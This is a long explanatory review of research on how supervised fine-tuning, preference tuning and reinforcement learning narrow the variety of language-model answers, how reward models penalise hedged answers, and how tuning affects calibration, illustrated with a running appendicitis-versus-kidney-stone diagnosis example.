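Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the typical responses may have been more accurate. In one of the four datasets, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

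Putting the estimates straight into the formula is also a problem, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the power applies to the probability of the whole response. Suppose each diagnosis in the running case came in one fixed response of 100 tokens. An estimate of 0.57 per unit of the average would then be 0.0057 per unit of the total, so the power at β = 0.1 would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the 50/30/20 split would only move to about 51/30/19. The 95/4/0.4 result therefore illustrates what a strong bias would do and is not a prediction from the HelpSteer data.

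The researchers found that, among equally correct responses, being one standard deviation more typical multiplied a response's odds of being judged more helpful by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. If a reward model reproduced the lower figure, optimal tuning at β = 0.1 would multiply the more typical response's odds by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33. So the bias could strongly favour a conventional response over an unusual one, but have little effect on the choice between two diagnoses stated in equally conventional language.

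### Why collapse can be the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode collapse, often blamed on too little exploration or a poor algorithm, can come from the training objective itself, because under common settings its optimum has a single peak. Even a perfect algorithm with unlimited computing power would then produce a collapsed model. They show that maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the model and a target distribution, T. Whether the optimal model keeps alternative answers therefore depends on whether T has more than one likely answer.

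In one common situation, two answers start equally likely but earn slightly different rewards. With a difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a common value in reinforcement learning, the better-rewarded answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability across answers, has the same weakness, because small differences in reward still become exponential differences in probability.

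In the other situation, several answers earn the same reward, as usually happens in RLVR when more than one answer passes the check. The exponential factors cancel, so the ratio between these answers stays where it started, whatever the value of β. If a check accepted both appendicitis and a kidney stone, the optimum would keep their ratio at 5 to 3, or about 62% to 38% once the rejected answers had gone, so the distribution would not collapse to one answer. But if the starting model had favoured appendicitis by 99 to 1, the optimum would keep that ratio too, even though both answers are equally acceptable.

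*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) instead blames the direction of the KL divergence. The usual form, reverse KL, is "mode-seeking", meaning that a model that can't match a target with several peaks does best by covering one of them well. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and penalizes a model heavily for neglecting any peak. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast matters mainly for simple models, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks if the target has them.

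They also show that switching the penalty to forward KL doesn't guarantee variety. The optimum becomes β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely, raters prefer one by 60% to 40%, and β = 0.1, the resulting split is about 89% to 11%. This is milder than the 98% to 2% under reverse KL, but still far from the raters' split. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could have a concentrated target and also fail to cover all of it.

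A KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but it can still leave an answer so rare that a person who asks once will almost certainly not see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), for example, uses a KL penalty together with an entropy bonus partly to avoid mode collapse. Because exp(reward/β) is always positive, any answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum. In the typicality example, however, the third possibility appears only about once in 250 responses, and someone would have to ask nearly 800 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After an 80% to 20% preference, the minority answer appears about once in a million responses.

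The alternatives keep a small probability, so training has not necessarily erased the model's knowledge of them. A different prompt has its own distribution of responses, so asking for several answers with their probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, may bring the alternatives back.

### Where trained models depart from the theory

The theory assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the model can represent any distribution, and that the reward model has learned the raters' odds exactly. Real training runs stop early and use imperfect reward models, so the formulas describe a distribution that training moves toward but may not reach.

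In one experiment, training reduced variety much less than the formulas might suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193 with both. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. Variety in wording increased. The starting model had probably already been through post-training, since its developers release the base version under a separate name, so some variety may have been lost before the experiment.

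In another experiment, the same researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave the same reward for both. According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their starting ratio at the optimum. Instead, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. When the researchers changed the rewards so that the optimum gave both numbers equal probability, many runs produced them about equally often. The model could therefore give both answers, and changing the target helped. But the theory of the optimum doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs, and any that settled on 2 had clearly moved away from the optimum.

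Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on what happens during training. In a simplified model, they show that the log of the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

π(a) A(a) − π(b) A(b)

where A is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose again that a check accepts both appendicitis and a kidney stone. The average reward starts at 0.8, so both answers beat it by 0.2. Appendicitis gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the kidney stone only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, because the model gives appendicitis more often and so receives more reward for it. The lead grows, which makes the next push even more unequal. The researchers' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by how often the answer appears.

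Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when training maximizes expected reward. However, their equation covers only the effect of the reward. With a KL penalty, a run that reached the optimum would return to the starting ratio of 5 to 3, but a run that stopped earlier could end with a much larger lead. Trained models can therefore be either more or less collapsed than the optimum.

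Dierking and colleagues ran experiments that come closer to the conditions of the theory. They trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For RLHF, they considered only the two listed answers, which let them calculate the objective exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They trained some reward models on unanimous preferences for one side, and others on data in which they had reversed the preference on 25% or 45% of the questions to imitate disagreement among raters.

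Across the training set-ups, the favoured side grew more dominant, even on topics left out of training. But the main measure was the share of questions where the favoured answer was the more likely of the two, so an answer with 51% of the probability counted the same as one with 99%. The results therefore show that a one-sided signal can give one view a consistent lead, but not how close each answer came to certainty. Supervised fine-tuning on one-sided examples had the same effect after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even though it uses no reward or KL penalty.

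## Where in training variety is lost, and how much of it was error

Preference tuning can narrow the range of answers a model gives, but so can supervised fine-tuning, and most assistants go through both. To find out which stage is responsible, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage, and they need to know how its developers trained it. The first public dispute on the subject went wrong because outsiders didn't know how the model had been trained.

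### The early dispute over RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus for the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Janus blamed RLHF in the original title, but then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. It later emerged that the company had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

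A second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. This model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. The researchers saw no strong reason for RLHF to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, partly because the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point.

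That reasoning was weaker than it looked, because a KL penalty of the usual strength still allows near certainty. The test also measured only next-token probabilities. As one commenter pointed out, a model could have many choices of wording at each step and still end every story with a wedding party. The researchers added a caveat when OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that RLHF had made the model's probabilities more concentrated and less well calibrated.

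Later studies compared training stages more carefully but disagreed about which one reduced variety. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but not meaningfully in instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the spread of next-token probabilities from the variety of finished responses, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. This helps to explain why the two sides of the Conjecture dispute saw different results. Researchers have since moved from asking whether RLHF causes collapse to asking how much variety each stage removes, on which tasks and with which training data.

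### One family of models, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed answer. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 15 tasks, including summarizing, coding, mathematics, following instructions, writing stories and discussing contested topics. Each task usually had 500 prompts. For each prompt, they collected 16 responses, removed any written reasoning so that only the final answers counted, and measured the average distance in meaning between those answers.

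The versions belong to three lines that share one base model. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The Instruct line is trained to answer directly, through the same three stages with different data. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RLVR. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

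| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 responses from the base model were about as varied as 3.4 completely different ones, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models.

The Instruct line's history is more complicated than its row suggests, because its developers started from the Think model after its SFT. With the base model's variety set to 100, the line's variety fell to 38 in that first round of SFT, rose to 62 in a second round on broader data, fell to 39 with DPO and ended at 34. DPO removed about as much variety as the second round had restored.

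The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more variety than SFT on only six of the 15 tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SFT removed 8% of the base model's variety and DPO removed 48%. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, SFT removed 65% and DPO removed 11%. Advice resembles both tasks in some ways, so no single figure describes how preference tuning affects it.

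The RL-Zero models kept their variety after reinforcement learning, but perhaps partly because training changed most of them so little. Most solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. RLVR also involves no preference judgements, so the result doesn't show what preference tuning would do to a base model.

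### Training data or training method

Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data as the cause, because the Think and Instruct lines used the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages. All the Think line's SFT examples came from two other models. It learned a narrow range of responses by imitating them, and its variety fell on every task. The Instruct line's examples came from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the variety that the first round of SFT had removed.

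DPO seems to have removed more variety where SFT had left more. The researchers suggest that DPO had little to change in the Think line because both the preferred and the rejected responses already resembled what the model would write. The Instruct model still had a wider spread of responses when DPO began, and DPO sharply reduced the less likely ones.

This is an observational comparison, and the two lines differ in more than the number of sources. The Instruct data left out written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. The Instruct DPO stage added longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Each line is a single training run, so we don't know how much the figures would change if the developers repeated it. Other model families or larger models could behave differently.

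The two lines also ended at nearly the same level, 38% and 34%, despite their different data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls, but not the final level, and that raising this level would probably require a different algorithm. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they say that data composition determines the collapse.

An experiment on training data supports part of their explanation. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned models on text written by other models and varied how diverse the sources were. Diverse sources could reduce the narrowing of the models' output.

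Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. They inserted an empty reasoning section to make the Think models skip this step, and concluded that doing so restored variety on none of the tasks. But in their figures for summaries of Reddit posts, the final model's mean distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. A judge model preferred these summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so much of the restored variety probably came from poor summaries.

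### Whether the lost answers were wrong

Losing variety is an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. The Think model solved far more of the mathematics problems than the base model, so some of the base model's spread must have been error. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with automatic checks and measured the mean distance among all 16 responses, then among only the correct ones. For example, if training reduced the first figure by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, half of the loss would count as real narrowing and the other half as the removal of errors.

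The share of the loss of variety that persisted among correct responses depended heavily on the task. It was 83% for following instructions with checkable requirements and 57% to 64% for mathematics. In coding, it was 38% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another set.

The 38% is doubtful because it doesn't match the averages in the same paper. On MBPP, the mean distance fell from 0.291 for the base model to 0.089 for Think, a drop of 0.202. Among correct programs, it fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, which is 65% of the total drop. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct. The published figure may come from another way of averaging, or may be the share due to removed errors, which would be 38% for Instruct. Correct programs also became considerably more similar in structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, two from the base model differed by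 0.93, compared with 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct.

The method has a weakness even where the figures agree. It needs at least two correct responses to a prompt, and the base model produced these less often than the tuned models did. The base model's correct responses may therefore come from easier problems, which perhaps have fewer correct solutions. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem also reach the same final answer, so they vary only in method and wording. A physician who no longer considers the kidney stone has lost a different answer, and these six tasks provide little evidence about that kind of loss.

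On TruthfulQA, the base model gave at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for the finished Think model and 19.6% for Instruct. First-attempt accuracy also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6% for Think and 8.1% for Instruct. Training therefore made some right answers harder to find on these questions. DPO contributed to this in the Think line, where the share of questions with at least one right answer fell from 21.5% to 13.8% during DPO, before RLVR reversed most of the drop.

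Contested topics have no list of right answers to check responses against. Both finished models lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, and a judge model preferred their responses to the base model's more than 90% of the time. Each response could be better while the set as a whole still left out a reasonable view. The Think model's responses still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. But contradictions can also come from incoherence, and Karouzos and colleagues could measure only how much variety was lost, not which views disappeared.

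### Fine-tuned models can also be too varied

A model with a wide spread of answers isn't necessarily closer to the right spread. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people by asking how often two independent answers to the same question match. If each answer a has probability p(a), the probability of a match is

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

Suppose the 50/30/20 split in the running case were the right target. Two answers drawn from it would match with probability 0.38. A model that always says appendicitis matches itself every time, which is 2.6 times the target rate. A model that gives each of the three answers a third of the time matches itself with probability 0.33, or 0.88 times the target rate, so it is slightly too varied.

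The researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the models, the typical ratio to the human figure was between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth model's ratio started close to 1. On programming problems, where the researchers measured the similarity of whole programs, two models produced less varied programs than human programmers did, and two produced more varied ones.

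They then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. On the programming problems, the models that had been too varied became less varied, and the others became more varied. But training on too few examples could move a model further from the human level. The model that had started near that level rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

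A theorem in the same paper explains why supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model. If p is the target distribution and q is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The objective of SFT is to reduce the KL divergence on the right. If training gets this down to 0.01, the two match probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that has learned its examples well must therefore have about as much variety as they do. This fits what happened in the Think line, where SFT may have worked as intended on examples that were too alike. It also means that imitation could preserve rival diagnoses if the examples contained them in the right proportions. But the spread of plausible diagnoses for a patient is different from the spread of opinion in a population, and harder to collect.

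### Losing correct answers without any preference data

Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can also remove correct answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average first-attempt success rate on two difficult benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, which means the model became less able to solve some problems that it could once have solved with repeated attempts.

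The explanation is the choice of training problems. In each round, the model attempts every problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is roughly 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it keeps shifting probability towards the solutions the model already produces most often. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks above the starting model's.

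Longer training on problems that the model can already solve is therefore one way to lose variety, though the RL-Zero models show that RLVR doesn't always have this effect. SFT can also reduce variety. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that during SFT on reasoning tasks, models improved at the first attempt while their success over many attempts fell rapidly, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

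### Similar answers from different companies

If each company's preference tuning narrowed its model in its own way, people could recover some alternatives by asking several assistants. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that this may not help much. They asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real users and collected 50 responses to each question from each model. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 0.81 and shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

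These numbers look more dramatic than they are, because any two responses to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues mention for reference is for responses to unrelated questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the models. Even when two responses to a question expressed different ideas, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of responses to the same question, Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8, with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The share of pairs above 0.8 is therefore still about two to three times what different ideas would produce, but the effect is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

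The best-known example needs a similar correction. Models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to produce two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of the original responses available to them used the river and only about 3% used weaving. The rest used dozens of other images. The river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell whether the models are narrower than people or have simply learned what people usually write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

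Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. The resemblance could come from shared pretraining data, from fine-tuning on text from the same few models, or from preference tuning, if raters at different companies all favour conventional text. The similarity between companies' models is a reason to doubt that a second assistant offers an independent opinion, but it doesn't show which training stage causes it.

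### How much of the blame preference tuning can bear

The Olmo 3 figures give a rough estimate of how much of the loss was directly due to preference tuning. In the Instruct line, SFT, DPO and RLVR together removed 66 points of the base model's variety. DPO, the preference-tuning stage, removed 23 of those points, or 35%. The Think line also lost 66 points before RLVR restored four, but DPO removed only four of the 66, or 6%. SFT was responsible for most of the remaining loss in this model family.

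There is reason to think that preference tuning's full share of the loss is larger. The models that wrote the SFT examples had themselves been post-trained. GPT-4, one source for the Instruct line, had been through RLHF, so imitating its responses could pass on narrowing from earlier preference tuning. DPO also came after SFT in both lines, when much of the variety was already gone. Because Olmo 3 used DPO, its figures don't show what RLHF with a separate reward model would have done.

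Jiang and colleagues found a sign that reward models could do additional harm. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared each response's average rating with its scores from six leading reward models. The two agreed much less among responses that people had rated about equally. If a reward model scores equally good answers differently, training will amplify a difference that raters did not see. Some of the drop in agreement is statistical, however, because a correlation tends to shrink when the items being compared are nearly alike.

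Some of the variety DPO removed was among wrong answers, but on the tasks with automatic checks, discounting this makes DPO only slightly less responsible for the loss. The Olmo 3 study reports the variety among all responses and among correct ones after each stage, so we can repeat the earlier calculation for DPO alone. In the Instruct line, about 70% of the loss remained among correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems, and about 80% or more on the instruction-following task and the two coding sets. On the sixth task, also mathematics, variety rose during DPO. The evidence so far supports treating preference tuning as a substantial cause of lost variety where earlier training has left several possible answers, and a minor one where SFT has already removed them. A developer who dropped preference tuning but kept imitating one or two other models would probably still get an assistant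 that gives nearly the same answer every time.

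## Why hedged answers lose to single answers, and what that does to calibration

An assistant that gives everyone the same response could still serve the patient with abdominal pain well if the response mentions the kidney stone. But during training, a response that admits doubt tends to score lower than one that simply says "appendicitis". Human raters mark uncertain wording down a little, reward models mark it down a lot, and automatic checks for the right answer give no credit for doubt. This encourages confident single answers, and it is one reason a tuned model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

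### Three kinds of hedge

A hedge is any wording that lowers the stated confidence in an answer. It can be a general disclaimer, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's appendicitis", or a probability, such as "appendicitis, 50%". A response can also name a rival answer: "It's probably appendicitis, but a kidney stone would fit too."

A reader can tell from either the disclaimer or the percentage that the diagnosis of appendicitis may be wrong, but not what else to look for.

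Researchers have mostly tested disclaimers and stated confidence. None of the three studies of raters and reward models described next compared responses that name an alternative answer with responses that don't. Naming an alternative is the kind of hedge that matters most in expert advice, and the studies' findings may not apply to it.

### How raters and reward models score hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the four preference datasets behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project for uncertain phrases and for emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's". Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose uncertain responses 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain responses 9% more often than emphatic ones.

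The comparison wasn't controlled, so raters may have rejected the uncertain answers because they were worse, not because of their wording. When Zhou and colleagues gave exam questions to nine chatbots from 2023, answers with uncertain phrases were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with emphatic ones. But training can amplify even a small preference. If the 9% means that plain responses won 54.5% of comparisons, optimal tuning at β = 0.1 would turn an even split between plain and uncertain responses into about 86% to 14%.

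The reward model had a much stronger bias than the raters. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, paired with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between plain and uncertain wording equals odds of about 360 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 for the raters. The two figures come from different texts, so the comparison is rough.

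In the GPT-3 family, the base and supervised fine-tuned models used more uncertain phrases than emphatic ones, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Without special instructions, only 5% of the chatbots' answers included any marker of confidence. Participants in a trivia game took plain answers as confident ones, relying on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour responses that state high confidence. They took responses from a standard test of reward models and appended random confidence scores, either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3 on a ten-point scale. When two copies of a response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the response was labelled in the test as the worse of a pair.

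Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn their bias toward high scores from raters who compared them. They may have extended a preference for confident wording to high scores. When Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence on a set of common-sense questions, the SFT versions gave a wide range of scores, while the versions trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones. In the researchers' own training runs, ordinary RLHF generally improved accuracy but made calibration worse than after SFT.

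Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, checked whether newer reward models still penalize disclaimers. They tested four recent models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The questions covered school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and varied reasoning tasks. For each question, the researchers compared an answer stated directly with the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that the rewards should follow this order:

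r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U marks the disclaimer. If the patient has appendicitis, "The answer is appendicitis" should score highest and "The answer is a kidney stone" lowest, with the two hedged versions in between.

This order would reward a model for hedging when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a direct answer scores 3 points if right and 0 if wrong, while a hedged answer scores 2 if right and 1 if wrong. If the probability of being right is p, a direct answer scores 3p on average and a hedged one scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Hedging therefore scores higher when p is below 50%, and the two would tie in the running case, where p is 50%.

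The reward models departed far from this order. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the leaderboard at the time, scored a wrong answer higher with the disclaimer than without it in only 0.7% to 10% of cases, depending on the question set. All five models usually favoured wrong answers without the disclaimer, although one model favoured those with it on a single question set.

Fein and colleagues also measured how often each model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. When only the correct answer had the disclaimer, this accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the older OpenAssistant model and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four recent ones, so better reward models were not less sensitive to hedging. On three of the four question sets, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one more than half the time.

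The researchers then corrected the scores without retraining the models. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates its score from them. Fein and colleagues recorded the activations for at least 500 examples from each question set, with and without the disclaimer. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction, p, that separates hedged answers from direct ones. For a new response with activations h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

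h_null = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the hedging component completely, and the model calculates the reward from what is left. The average penalty for the disclaimer was then between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model. Accuracy on a general test of reward models changed by less than half a point on average.

The correction also introduced some errors. When Skywork-Llama-8B had identified the correct answer, it should have scored the direct version above the hedged one. It did so 93% to 100% of the time before the correction but only 59% to 74% afterward, so it would sometimes reward a needless disclaimer. But the corrected scores depended more on whether the model had identified the correct answer. When it had ranked a wrong answer first, the direct version of the correct answer scored higher than the hedged one only 23% to 51% of the time, down from 87% to 100%.

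Stated confidence was harder to correct. The researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They then measured the correlation between the favoured label and whether the reward model got the question right. For one model, removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the two models built on Llama, which started with the best correlations, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10. Removing only half of the component along each direction slightly raised both correlations above their starting values.

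Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so we don't know how much more often it would hedge, or whether it would hedge in the right places. They also didn't test responses that name rival answers. Such responses may score poorly because they are usually longer, and the four recent reward models penalized length. When the researchers padded correct solutions to school math problems to more than twice their length, the models' accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points. However, the padding added no new possibilities, and a reward model might score a useful alternative differently.

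### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer should never leave a question blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the same incentive applies to language models, because developers optimize them to do well on tests where guessing improves the score.

In the running case, naming appendicitis scores 0.5 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a diagnosis with a 5% chance of being right would score higher on average than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

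A benchmark only influences which models developers build and release, but RLVR uses the same kind of score to change the model directly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward ignores confidence. A wrong diagnosis stated with 95% confidence therefore gets the same reward as the same diagnosis stated with 50% confidence.

Naming an alternative diagnosis does not increase the reward either. If the check grades only the final answer, "appendicitis, though possibly a kidney stone" earns the same 0.5 as "appendicitis". If the check rejects responses that contain two diagnoses, the hedged answer earns 0.

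Deducting points for wrong answers discourages guessing when the model is unsure. If a wrong answer loses λ points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 50%, so naming appendicitis breaks even with abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should abstain unless it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

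The Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, rewards honest confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the response states q, the average cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability q equals the true probability p. If the true probability of appendicitis is 50%, stating 50% gives an expected penalty of 0.25, while stating 95% gives 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.95², or about 0.45.

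One experiment shows how strongly models respond to these incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, and most of these were questions it would have answered wrongly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

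But it also answered fewer questions correctly, about 18% of the total. The reward has the opposite flaw to the usual one, because a model that always abstained would earn the maximum reward. "I don't know" is also a blanket disclaimer, so the patient would not learn about the kidney stone even from well-chosen abstentions.

### Calibration before and after tuning

Hu and colleagues divide miscalibration into four kinds. A model has semantic miscalibration when its confidence in its answers doesn't reflect how often they are right. It has probabilistic miscalibration when its outputs don't follow a distribution given in the prompt, such as a coin flip that should come up heads 70% of the time. Miscalibration is distributional when the model's answers cover too little of the range of valid ones, and metacognitive when its estimates of its own competence are wrong. Hu and colleagues present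 these as overlapping ways to diagnose a failure and don't claim that all four have a single cause.

#### Confidence and correctness

Most of the evidence comparing models before and after tuning concerns semantic miscalibration, starting with OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites that report as evidence that tuning can damage calibration.

Models can still become better calibrated from one generation to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. This doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, which would require comparing a tuned model with its own base version.

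Hu and colleagues looked for calibration measurements in the reports on major models released since then, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found none. Recent evidence therefore comes mainly from open models, many of them fairly small.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in its answer, and counted errors made at 95% confidence or more. The table gives each figure before and after tuning.

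| Model | Accuracy | Errors at 95%+ confidence | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold after tuning, but this overstates the damage because the tuned models also gave many more confident answers that were right. A well-calibrated model would get at most 5% of its answers wrong when its confidence is 95% or more. The base models got 2.6% to 3.9% of these answers wrong, and the tuned models got 10.5% to 25.6% wrong.

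Part of the change came from the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message to a tuned assistant. In a separate comparison of three model pairs, Huang and colleagues also tested the tuned models without the template, using bare prompts like those given to the base models. The tuned models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often as the base models, and the researchers concluded that changes to the models' weights (their internal numbers) caused most of the problem.

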